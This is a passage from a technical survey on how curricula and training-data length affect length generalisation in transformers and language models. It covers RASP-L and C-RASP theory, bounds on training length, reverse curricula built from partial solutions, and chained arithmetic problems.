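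- **Voting:** they trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. There are many ways to be wrong and only one to be right, so models that make mistakes seldom make the same ones. When models that could multiply five-digit numbers tried five digits by six, 31% of their answers were right on average. Among the answers that passed the vote, 93.3% were right.

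With both filters and written-out steps, the models progressed from five-digit to nine-digit multiplication in 31 rounds with nearly perfect accuracy. Without them, accuracy on six-digit multiplication was only 13.7% after seven rounds. Even with written-out steps, increasing both numbers from five digits to six at once worked badly, so the schedule lengthened one number at a time.

Voting also worked in mazes, where models trained on paths of up to nine moves learned to find paths of 30. Voting did about as well as a program that checked the answers. Checking that every move was legal helped much more than checking only that the path ended in the right place.

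Lee and colleagues deliberately added wrong answers to the training set and found that training still worked if the proportion of them was low enough. The models tolerated a higher proportion in round 20 than in round 5. Errors resembling the model's own, such as missing digits, did more damage than random ones. The models tended to memorise their old mistakes rather than correct them, but often still generalised to longer problems.

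As training went on, the models could also handle larger increases in problem length. By adding several lengths per round, Lee and colleagues cut the number of rounds needed to reach ten-digit multiplication from 41 to 19. However, they chose those lengths by checking the model's answers against the correct ones, which would not be possible if the correct answers were unknown.

The method also needs new problems of controllable difficulty and a model that already generalises slightly beyond its training. Models that tried to multiply without writing out the steps did not generalise well enough to produce usable answers for the next round.

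## Theory of when longer inputs can be handled

A model that has learned to add 16-digit numbers can often add 17-digit numbers, even though none of its training examples were that long. Several rules can fit all the training examples but give different answers on longer inputs, so the model's success on those inputs depends on which rule it has learned.

### Two rules that agree on short strings

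Suppose a learner reads strings of a's and b's and answers yes or no. The answer is yes under the "even" rule when the number of a's is even, and under the "capped" rule only when that number is 0, 2 or 4. The two rules give the same answer on all 62 strings of one to five letters. Of the 64 strings of length six, they differ only on aaaaaa. At length 20, they differ on nearly half of all strings.

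A learner that has seen all 62 short strings with their answers has no evidence favoring either rule. Seeing them again, or in a different order, adds none. Training on strings of up to 50 letters leaves the same problem for longer strings, because a capped rule with a limit of 50 would also fit the training data.

Something other than the data must therefore determine which rule the learner ends up with. Different networks tend to learn different rules, as Ebrahimi and colleagues' LSTM and transformer did on parity.

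### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict which algorithms transformers tend to learn. They started from RASP, a programming language in which each operation corresponds to something a transformer can do. A RASP program can change each token's value separately, or combine values from several tokens by comparing them, much as attention does. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that a transformer can perform but has difficulty learning. For example, a RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't divide a position by two.

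The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer will probably handle longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs. The conjecture rests on a simple model of learning, in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set.

Counting, in which a model given 2 and 5 has to write 2, 3, 4, 5, passes the test. A short program looks up the two numbers, writes the first, and keeps adding one to the last number written until it reaches the second. Each new number needs only one pass through the network, so the same program works for any length. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. Transformers trained on sequences that all had the same length did not generalise at all, presumably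 because a program that stops after a fixed number of steps also fits such data.

Models trained on parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s, fail on longer strings. The obvious method goes through the string one symbol at a time, which requires a loop. The alternative is to add up all the 1s at once and check whether the total is even, but longer strings produce totals that never occurred in training. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy was no better than guessing on strings five tokens longer than those in training.

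The conjecture also suggested a remedy for parity, which was to label each position in the string and have the model write out the label of every 1, followed by the parity so far. Each step then needed only a short program, and models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols were perfect at 50. The labels may be essential, since Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers wrote running totals without labels and still failed. Writing out steps can also make a model less accurate, as it did when the task was to find the most common symbol in a list. That task already has a short program, and the intermediate steps needed a longer one.

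An experiment on the logical "and" tested the preference more directly. The model had to determine whether all 20 bits of a string were 1, but the last five bits were 1 in every training example. A rule that ignored those five bits would have fitted the training data perfectly, but the transformer learned to check all 20 and made no mistakes when a 0 appeared among the last five. In RASP-L, searching the whole string for a 0 takes one line, and ignoring some positions would take more code.

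Zhou and colleagues found no short program for the tasks on which models failed, but one may still exist, which weakens the evidence. The conjecture also doesn't predict how far beyond the training length a model will generalize.

### A version that can be proved

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced RASP-L with a precisely defined language called C-RASP. Its programs count how many positions so far meet some condition and compare the counts, for example to check whether a string has more a's than b's. They proved that no C-RASP program computes parity, and that copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length are outside the wider class of functions their theory covers.

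Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner that fits every string up to length n/2 perfectly and, among the transformers that do so, picks one that is nearly the simplest by a particular measure. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for large enough n the learner is also correct on every string up to length n. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many candidate rules. Each wrong rule fails at some length, so long enough training strings eliminate them all.

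This explains the failure on parity. The even rule has no C-RASP program, but every capped rule has one, because a program can list the allowed counts. A learner limited to C-RASP programs can therefore fit short parity strings only with something like a capped rule.

The theory's predictions have agreed well with experiments using ordinary training. Huang and colleagues took 17 simple string-recognition tasks, found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 tasks and failed on the other four. But the theorem gives no figure for "large enough", so it can't be used to work out how long the training strings need to be.

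### How long the training strings must be

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, asked whether that length can be calculated. For each pair of different rules that programs up to a certain size can express, there is a shortest string on which the two rules disagree. The longest of these strings has length N, and a learner that has seen the answers to every string up to that length can eliminate every wrong rule. The even rule and the capped rule above first disagree at length six, so N is at least six for any class that contains both.

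For C-RASP programs, no algorithm can calculate N or even an upper limit on it. The same is true of transformers that have two or more layers and do not round numbers inside attention. The proof uses equations with whole-number unknowns, such as x · y = z. For any such equation, Yang and colleagues construct a program that accepts only strings that encode a solution. For example, the string for 3 · 2 = 6 has three x's followed by two blocks, each with three z's and one y. It also includes marked copies of these letters, which help the program check that the blocks are equal.

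If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string, as the rule "always no" does. If it has one, the program must accept some string no longer than N. Anyone who could calculate N could therefore find out whether an equation has a solution by running the program on every string up to that length. Matiyasevich's work established that no algorithm can decide this for all equations.

For each program size, N is finite, but it grows faster than any function an algorithm can compute. This is a worst case, and many individual tasks need only short strings. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) had already established limits for simpler programs. One-layer programs with constants no larger than T, such as the program for "more a's than b's", need training strings of length at most about T².

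Yang and colleagues also proved a computable limit on N for transformers that round all numbers, including those inside attention, to a fixed number of bits. If such a transformer spreads its attention evenly over a long enough text, each token's weight rounds to zero. It can therefore count only up to some maximum, which makes its rules easier to tell apart. For these transformers, N grows at most exponentially with the size of the transformer.

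Telling some rules apart requires very long training strings. A one-layer transformer with 10-bit numbers can recognise strings with at least 1,024 a's. On every string of up to 1,023 letters, this rule gives the same answers as a rule that always answers "no". With 20-bit numbers, two such rules can agree on every string shorter than about a million letters. Real computers use fixed precision, so this class of transformers is the more realistic one, but the guarantee can require impractically long training strings.

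### The number of examples

A learner also needs enough examples. Even a two-letter alphabet has about a million strings of length 20, so seeing every string up to length N is usually impossible. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved that a much smaller selection is enough for fixed-precision transformers and for C-RASP programs that don't nest one count inside another. They used strings with short descriptions, such as "a million a's, then one b". The number of strings needed grows exponentially with the size of the program, whereas earlier results allowed it to grow as an exponential of an exponential. Some of the strings are still extremely long.

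The result from Zetzsche and colleagues helps explain an awkward case for C-RASP. Capped rules have programs, so the theory predicts that transformers should eventually learn them, yet in experiments transformers fail even when the cap is only 50. A program for a capped rule has to list every allowed count, so its size grows in proportion to the cap, while a program for "more than 50 a's" only has to store the number 50. The number of examples proven sufficient is therefore exponential in the cap for capped parity and far lower for simple counting, a task on which Zetzsche and colleagues found that transformers generalised almost perfectly. This doesn't prove that capped parity needs that many examples.

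### A few long examples or many short ones

Longer examples can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose the task is to say whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. No string shorter than 15 letters can contain them all. Among random strings of exactly 15 letters, only about one in 335,000 does, so a learner could see 100,000 examples without a positive one. At 50 letters, about 60% of random strings contain every letter, which makes a positive example about 200,000 times as likely.

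Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, turned this idea into a theorem about fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. As such a transformer reads a string, it can add to the facts it has registered about the text but never lose any. They compared a transformer that computes the correct rule with one that a learner has found, using a simple machine that moves between states and never returns to one it has left. If the two transformers disagree on a long string, deleting the letters that don't change the machine's state gives a shorter string on which they also disagree. There is therefore a length C such that any two of these transformers that agree on every string up to length C agree on all strings.

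With an alphabet of s letters, each random letter has at least a 1/s chance of moving the machine on until it can go no further. Let a(K) be the probability of at least C such moves in K letters. After training on N random strings of up to K letters, the error rate on strings of any greater length is, with high probability, at most

c / (N · a(K)),

where c depends on the alphabet and the sizes of the two transformers. Below length C, a(K) is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, however large N is.

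At K = C, a(K) is 1/sᶜ. For a two-letter alphabet and C = 20, that is about one in a million, so the guarantee requires about a million times as many examples as it would with very long strings. At K = 40, a(K) is 56%. Doubling the length of the examples therefore cuts the number needed by a factor of about 590,000, and the total amount of text by about 295,000. Even longer examples could reduce the number by at most a further factor of 1.8, so beyond this point it is better to add examples than to lengthen them. In general, the best use of a fixed amount of text is to train on strings a little longer than s · C.

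The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so learners may do better. But Henry and colleagues constructed tasks where the error depends on the number and length of the examples as in the formula, up to a constant factor.

They tested the prediction on ordinary transformers with three kinds of task:

- **Alphabet:** has every letter appeared yet?
- **Alternation:** does the string contain at least a certain number of alternating blocks of a's and b's?
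- **Following letters:** which letters have so far come directly after the current one?

In all three tasks, training on longer strings could greatly reduce the number of strings needed for good accuracy at five times the training length. Harder versions of each task needed both longer strings and more of them. The size of the trained network mattered less than the theorem suggests.

These experiments support the shape of the trade-off but not its exact size. The theorem's constants are too large to give useful numbers for real networks. Henry and colleagues also kept only the training runs that fitted every training example, so the results don't show how often training on long strings fails altogether.

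### Which rule gradient training finds

All these guarantees assume an idealised learner. Yang and colleagues' learner can compare every possible program with the data. One of Henry and colleagues' learners takes any transformer that fits all the examples, while another tries random parameter settings until one fits. None of these learners makes gradual updates or can get stuck. Theorems about gradient training, such as Ran-Milo and colleagues' result on following chains, exist only for much simpler networks or particular tasks.

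The learner that tries random settings is probably the closest to real training, because it favours rules that many settings produce. For each task, Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculated how the share of a one-layer transformer's settings that answer every string of length n correctly shrinks as n grows. They then trained the same networks in the usual way on strings of up to 51 symbols and tested them at ten times that length, where guessing would score 50%. The approximate falls in the table follow from their formulas.

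| Task | Fall in the share of correct settings over a tenfold increase in length | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Give the first symbol | None | 100% |
| Say whether 1s outnumber 0s | 16-fold | 83% |
| Give the symbol at a stated position | 1,000-fold | 60% |
| The same, with a modified network | 10-fold | 85% |

Finding the symbol at position k is difficult because attention has to peak at the right place for every k, and one kind of parameter error grows with k². Zhu and Chiang changed the network so that this error no longer grew with length, and accuracy rose from 60% to 85%. This is good evidence that the share of correct settings affects what training finds. The one exception was the network that compared 1s and 0s, where adding a wave-like position encoding made correct settings much rarer at long lengths, but accuracy was slightly higher, at 88%.

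Unlike the idealised learners, gradient training also depends on factors such as the random initial parameters, the order of the data and when training stops. Even when the examples don't change, training can move from a rule that generalises to one that doesn't, which may have happened in Vasylenko and colleagues' longer runs.

### Consequences for curricula

If two rules agree on every string up to the longest in training, those strings cannot show which rule is right, regardless of their number or order. The idealised learners depend only on the set of examples, so order makes no difference to them. Gradient training is sensitive to order, so a curriculum might steer it towards the better rule. But nothing in the data would guarantee that, and the trainer would need some longer problems to check whether it had worked.

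An experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite, fits this account. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters that were trained on 15-digit addition could not add 20-digit numbers. Models trained on 30 digits generalised to 60, while adding more examples beyond a certain point made little difference. A curriculum of only very short problems may therefore do worse than one that has fewer problems but includes some of moderate length. Zhou and colleagues showed that the variety of addition problems also matters. Random sums seldom require carrying a 1 across many columns, and models trained on them that wrote their answers in the normal order failed on longer sums that did. The models generalised to these sums once the training set included long and short carries in equal proportion.

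The length needed also depends on how many rules the learner can choose from. FLoP's proof engine offered only valid moves, which probably left few rules that fitted the proof of 1 · 1 = 1 but failed on longer proofs. Lee and colleagues' models made their own longer examples, but a model's answers follow the rule it has already learned. If that rule is capped, the model's answers to longer strings will reflect the cap, and five models with the same bias may all vote for the capped answers.

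Short problems can still help get training started. The theorems assume that the learner can fit the long examples, which Zaremba and Sutskever's tape-reading networks could not do without a curriculum. But eliminating the wrong rules requires problems long enough for the candidate rules to give different answers.

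## Language models started from partial solutions

A trainer can start a language model in the middle of a solution just by putting the first part of the solution after the question. The model writes the rest, and a program checks the final answer and gives a reward if it is right. A reverse curriculum shortens the given part as the model improves, until the model starts from the question alone.

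*Backplay* and Salimans and Chen's method needed a simulator that could restore earlier states. A language model's state is the text so far, so resetting it only requires giving it that text. The text also contains everything that has happened, so the model has the memory that a learner started in the middle of Pitfall lacked.

The odds are the same as in the cliff walk. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will write a full solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If it is given the first eight steps, it will succeed once in four attempts.

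In real solutions, the difficulty is spread less evenly. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QuestA*, gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters eight attempts at each of about 26,000 hard mathematics problems. The model failed every attempt on 3,812 problems without help, on 3,155 when given the first quarter of the solution, and on only 143 when given the first half. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, saw a similar jump on single problems, where success stayed near zero until the given text included a key idea. A curriculum that shortens the given part by equal amounts may therefore include one stage nearly as hard as the whole problem.

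### Strict order against mixed starting points

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, were among the first to start language models from partial solutions. They trained Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, to imitate worked solutions, then continued with reinforcement learning. They chose five or six starting points in each solution, at line breaks where there were any. One version moved the starting point strictly backwards from the end. The other, called R3, mixed all the starting points throughout training.

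The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and the average over eight sets of problems in mathematics, logic, reading and inference. The models received only the question in these tests.

| Training | GSM8K | Average of eight sets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.6% | 60.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning from the question | 44.7% | 61.5% |
| Then strict reverse order | 47.7% | 62.8% |
| Then mixed starting points (R3) | 50.5% | 65.6% |

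Despite the paper's title, the best version mixed the starting points together instead of using them in order. Under the strict order, accuracy dropped sharply whenever the stage changed. Xi and colleagues suspected that the model was overfitting to simple patterns in the early stages and losing what it had learned, much as Collier and Beel's networks forgot short sequences. Leaving the hardest starting points out of the mixture lowered accuracy the most, while leaving out the easiest lowered it only a little. The reinforcement learning scores are the best that each run reached, so they are probably all somewhat too high.

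### Adjusting the help for each problem

In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) thought the weakness of earlier methods was using a single schedule for all problems. They mention a study by Havrilla and colleagues in which moving the start backwards gave negligible gains. Their method, AdaBack, keeps a separate range for each problem, from which it picks the share of the solution to reveal. Suppose it reveals 60% of a solution and the model makes eight attempts at the rest. If the average reward is below one half, AdaBack picks the next share from between 60% and the current upper limit. Otherwise, it picks from between zero and 60%. One time in ten, the model gets no help, because it will have none in the final test.

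One test of AdaBack used an artificial task with 16 steps. The model reads 16 bits. For each one, it writes any bit it chooses and then a check bit, which must be 1 if the input bits and chosen bits so far contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. All 16 check bits have to be right, so random guessing succeeds about once in 65,000 attempts.

A Llama model with a billion parameters first imitated 1,024 correct solutions, which taught it the format but not the rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made no progress. With AdaBack, which starts the model from partial solutions, the model learned the task in fewer than 700 updates. This is good evidence that partial solutions let the model learn a task it could not learn through ordinary reinforcement learning.

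R3's mixture had reached a reward of only 0.8 on the same task after more than 16,000 updates, so the order mattered a great deal here. The earlier calculation for random starts along a demonstration predicts roughly this gap, a factor equal to the number of steps.

On ordinary mathematics problems, the gap nearly disappeared. Amani and colleagues compared AdaBack and R3 using the same solutions and rewards. The table gives their accuracy without help on three problem sets, of which DeepScaleR is the hardest.

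| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, R3 | 41.5% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| 1 billion parameters, AdaBack | 39.2% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| 3 billion parameters, R3 | 74.2% | 19.2% | 9.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, AdaBack | 73.3% | 19.1% | 10.6% |

Amani and colleagues point out that GSM8K solutions contain only a few reasoning steps, so a good training order can't help much. The solutions also divide at line breaks, which suits R3, while AdaBack cuts them at arbitrary points.

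AdaBack made no difference for models that could already solve nearly all the training problems, such as an instruction-tuned Llama model trained on MATH. That model's training reward levelled off within a few hundred updates with or without partial solutions.

### From finishing a solution to starting one

In a game, different routes lead to the same place, so practice from the top of a ladder helps any player who gets there. A language model might never write the opening it was given. The chance that it produces a particular solution unaided is

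P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening).

*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) points out that training a model only to complete a solution from a given opening raises its chance of finishing from that opening. If the model writes that opening once in a million attempts, finishing it perfectly is almost no use by itself. A reverse curriculum eventually makes the model practise the opening too, and by then the model may already have learned something about how to start.

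Setlur and colleagues tested this by training models only on problems that came with the opening of a solution. Updates rewarded the models only for what they wrote after the given text. Success rose first with openings about as long as those used in training, then with shorter ones, and eventually with none. When all the training openings were very long, success without an opening improved more slowly, but the improvement was measurable after 800 updates. Learning to finish solutions therefore helped the models start them, an effect Setlur and colleagues call back-generalization. It resembles length generalisation because the unaided model has to find parts of a solution that it was always given in training, but the problems are the same.

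The models did more than memorise the openings. On one problem, more than half of the given openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in about 90% of its answers. During training it gradually switched from the theorem to another approach, which it had initially tried less than 2% of the time. It made the same switch when given the question without an opening. Since the parameters are shared, an update that changes how the model continues a solution can also change how it begins one.

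In another experiment, Setlur and colleagues gave the model a hard problem with its full solution, followed by a second, related problem, and trained it to solve the second. Afterwards, the model solved the second problem within four attempts 63% of the time, and the first, without its solution, 60% of the time. Ordinary training on the second problem alone reached 18% on that problem and helped little with the first. Pairing unrelated problems gave no such benefit. This suggests that the solved problem must be relevant to the one the model practises on, though the experiment involved only three problems.

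Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, offer a more specific explanation. Models that reason at length often restate earlier steps, check them and go back to try something else. When a model does this after being given the opening of a solution, it also practises reasoning from near the beginning of the problem. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the opening. It then solved more problems with the opening but fewer without it. This is fairly direct evidence that going back over the opening helps transfer, and it shows that results with a hint can improve while results without one get worse.

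### Fixed hints and random cuts

If skill transfers this readily, the given part of the solution may not need to shrink on a schedule. PrefixRL, Setlur and colleagues' full method, cuts each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and trains on the resulting partial solutions together with the bare question. They used 1,000 problems that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. PrefixRL reached a given level of success on the bare questions about twice as fast as the best alternative, which imitated the solutions before reinforcement learning, and its final success rate was more than three times as high. This comparison includes the computing time spent finding the solutions.

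POPE uses one fixed opening per problem. Qu and colleagues chose the shortest opening of a human solution, from a few evenly spaced lengths, that let the model succeed at least once. Half the training problems included the opening and half did not. The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has four billion parameters. It had failed each of the 256 problems 128 times. The table shows how often it later solved them without help.

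| Training | One attempt | At least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Imitating the full human solution | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Imitating the opening and a correct ending by the model | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without openings | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% |

POPE had a modest advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning when the model got one attempt at each problem, and a larger one when it got 16. The advantage was much larger when the training set also contained 1,000 easy problems. With that training set, the model trained with POPE solved 14.0% of the hard problems in one attempt. The model trained the ordinary way solved only 2.2%, because it improved mainly on problems it could already solve.

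By the strict test, these results don't establish reach, since ordinary training also rose well above zero. They show that openings can make learning from very rare successes much more efficient. The same is true of *QuestA*, whose ablations are useful for separating the effect of hints from that of training on hard problems. Li and colleagues trained their model for 2,000 updates and averaged its unaided accuracy over five sets of competition problems:

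- **Before training:** 53.1%.
- **No hints:** 60.4%.
- **Half of the solution throughout:** 60.3%.
- **Half for 100 updates, then a quarter:** 63.3%.

About seven of the ten points gained came from training on the hard problems without hints. Hints of half the solution added nothing to the final score, though the schedule that shortened the hints passed the no-hint score in about half as many updates. Li and colleagues credit the shortening, but they report no run with quarter-length hints from the start, so a quarter may just be a better length than a half. A third stage with no hints brought no further improvement.

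The opening of a solution may also be the wrong part to give. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) compares hints at the most important steps with hints that always reveal the first 25% of the solution. With the same model, data and computing budget, the average score over six tests was 62.6% with the important steps and 58.8% with the openings. The first quarter often covers routine work and stops before the idea the model is missing. Choosing hints by importance means giving up the reverse curriculum's simple rule of starting near the end and moving back.

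### Imitating the whole solution

A trainer who has a complete solution could also have the model imitate it. Whether this works seems to depend on how well the model already reasons. Amani and colleagues' Llama model with a billion parameters had much to learn from the solutions, and imitation before reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 7.9% to 36.7%. AdaBack reached 39.2% without imitation and 43.2% with it.

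Imitating human solutions lowered the accuracy of Qu and colleagues' Qwen model from 48% to 34% on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The model had already learned to reason at length and check its work as it went, while human solutions are written in a very different style. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning made practically no more hard problems solvable than reinforcement learning alone. A solution that is a poor example to imitate can still be a useful starting point, as with FLoP's padded proofs.

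### Dependence on hints and solutions

A model that can finish a solution may still depend on having the opening. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this dependence. For each correct answer the model gives with a hint, take the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer is with the hint than without it. The average, ρ, is the hint reliance. If p is the success rate without the hint and p_h the rate with it, then

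p ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ).

Suppose the model succeeds half the time with a hint, and its correct answers are typically ten times as likely with the hint as without it. Then it succeeds at least 5% of the time without the hint. If those answers are typically a million times as likely with the hint, the lower bound drops to one success in two million attempts. The actual rate may be much higher, because the model could solve the problem in other ways. The bound also applies only to the model at one point in training and doesn't predict the effect of further training.

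Another risk of very long openings is that an answer checker would reward a model even if it skipped the reasoning it was supposed to practise. According to *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), a model given nearly the whole solution may skip that reasoning and just state the answer.

All these methods also need at least part of a useful solution, and the main ones take it from a complete, correct solution. Qu and colleagues used solutions written by people, and Li and colleagues used solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Setlur and colleagues sampled answers from the model they were training until one was correct. This removes the need for a teacher, but finding one solution takes about 10,000 attempts if the model succeeds once in 10,000. They also found that solutions from a Qwen model worked about as well for training the Llama model as the Llama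 model's own solutions. None of these sources helps with a problem that no available model or person can solve. Qu and colleagues add that a model may lack the knowledge to use a hint.

*Depth Before Breadth* (2026) applies a reverse curriculum to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions and reading the results. It starts them near the end of a record of a successful attempt, and moves the starting point earlier once they succeed reliably. If the actions before the starting point changed files or a database, the trainer has to restore those as well as the text.

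## Language models trained on problems of increasing length

To start a model partway through a solution, a trainer needs the solution. A problem-order curriculum always starts the model from the question, so the trainer needs only problems of different lengths and a way to check the answers.

### Problems that give no signal

In the usual training method, a program checks only the final answer, and the model learns from differences in reward among several answers to the same question. It therefore learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong or always gets right.

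Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p and answers it G times. The group contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With eight answers, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect ones is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, but 8% for a problem it solves 1% or 99% of the time. A long problem may therefore be useless for training at first, become useful as the model improves, and become useless again once the model always solves it.

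This is the main argument for raising the difficulty during training. The calculation suggests that a good order saves time, because a random mixture of lengths wastes time on problems of the wrong difficulty. It does not suggest that a mixture must fail, since a mixture nearly always includes some problems of the right difficulty.

### Chains of school problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long problems by joining short ones from GSM8K, so that each answer supplies a number in the next problem. In one chain, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that. She has half the money and her family gives her $45, so she still needs $5. The 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that James writes to each of two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year. The model earns a reward only if its final answer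 is 1,040.

In the main experiment, Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, for 200 updates on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Each update used one chain and 16 answers to it. They checked the model every 50 updates and began the next stage from the version that did best on separate validation problems.

The table gives accuracy by the number of problems in the chain. The three comparison runs had the same computing budget as the curriculum.

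| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Random mixture of one to five | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
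| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

The curriculum nearly tripled accuracy on chains of four and five. Training only on chains of five did not improve accuracy on them, so the result nearly demonstrates reach. It does not quite meet the strict test because the untrained model could already solve a few of them.

Chains of six, seven and eight were longer than any in training. The curriculum raised accuracy on them from almost nothing to between 2% and 4%, a small degree of length generalisation. The trained model also kept its lead when Motwani and colleagues allowed up to 128 attempts per problem. They take this as evidence that it had gained a new ability, since training that only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent should help less as the number of attempts grows.

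After an intermediate stage of training on chains of up to three problems, the model solved 15.6% of chains of four, up from 6.7% originally. Much of this gain could come from solving the first three problems more often, since success on chains of three rose from 20.1% to 37.8%. That improvement alone would have raised success on chains of four to about 12.6% if the fourth problem had stayed as hard as before. The gain is still useful because it gives the next stage more correct answers to learn from.

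### Why chains are harder than their parts

The untrained model solved 82.8% of single problems but only 35% of chains of two. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 69% of the chains. Motwani and colleagues attribute the gap to skills that single problems don't require, such as keeping track of earlier answers and using them in the right place.

One of their examples shows this kind of mistake. The untrained model correctly worked out that Peter had paid $20. It should then have used 20 as the number of gallons of root beer in the next problem, but it divided by four and used 5. Its final answer was −20. The trained model carried every answer forward correctly and got the right answer, 25.

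Poor tracking may not explain the whole gap, because putting a new number into a problem changes the arithmetic and can make the second problem in a chain harder than the original. But practice at joining problems evidently mattered, since training on single problems hardly improved accuracy on longer chains, while training on chains of two raised accuracy on them to 56%.

### Gains on other tests

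Motwani and colleagues also tested the model on harder mathematics, though all its training problems came from school word problems. The middle column shows results for ordinary reinforcement learning on single GSM8K problems.

| Test | Before training | Single problems | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| GSM-Symbolic, harder version | 43.1% | 47.6% | 52.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
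| AIME 2025 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The score on AIME 2024 doubled, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the model went from solving about one and a half to about three on average. The gains on the first two tests are more reliable, though some of them may come from more training, since the paper describes its comparison runs as having equal computing budgets only for the chained problems.

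Outside mathematics, accuracy on a set of logic problems rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, but fell slightly in geometry and in a test based on the Game of Life. The method also worked with Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 6.7% of chains of four problems after training on chains of up to three, up from 1.3%. With a larger Qwen model and chains made from MATH problems, average accuracy over one to four problems rose from 45.5% to 50.7%, compared with 47.8% after ordinary training on single problems. The larger model could already solve 26% of chains of four, so it needed less help getting started.

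Long training problems can be expensive to collect, so Motwani and colleagues also tested whether a curriculum could use fewer of them. They compared two training sets. The first had equal numbers of chains of each length, and the second had half as many chains of four problems but more single problems. The second set used about 24% more training text and gave almost the same accuracy on chains of four, 16.1% compared with 16.6% for the first.

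### What the proof assumes

The accompanying theory claims an exponential saving. Let q₁ be the chance of getting the first problem in a chain right, q₂ the chance of getting the second right after the first, and so on. The chance of solving a chain of h problems is

s_h = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_h.

If the model samples N answers, the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update is proportional to N · s_h. Since s_h shrinks exponentially with length, training directly on long chains requires exponentially many samples per update. Under the curriculum, the model masters the earlier problems before it trains on a new one, so the number of samples needed per update grows only linearly with the length of the longest chain.

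In the proof, the model stays at each stage until it gets each problem right about 93% of the time, which is the accuracy it needs to solve a chain of ten half the time. In the experiment, the model moved on after 200 updates, when it was solving 56% of chains of two and 38% of chains of three. The theory therefore explains why a curriculum could work but doesn't describe the one that Motwani and colleagues ran.

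The proof also gives each position in the chain its own parameters, so practice on short chains can't improve the skill needed only at later positions. This simplifies the analysis, but it rules out the kind of length generalisation in which a model learns one procedure and repeats it.

By the same analysis, the curriculum has a much smaller advantage over a random mixture of lengths. With H lengths in the mixture, about one update in H is useful at any time, so training takes about H times as long as with the curriculum, or about five times as long for chains of up to five. The exponential saving comes from including short chains, and ordering the chains by length saves only a further factor of about H.

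### No advantage over random order

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig and colleagues found no such saving. Besides the arithmetic chains of one to five steps, they used problems that combine many facts in one inference, and puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles had three to six characters in training and seven to ten in the test.

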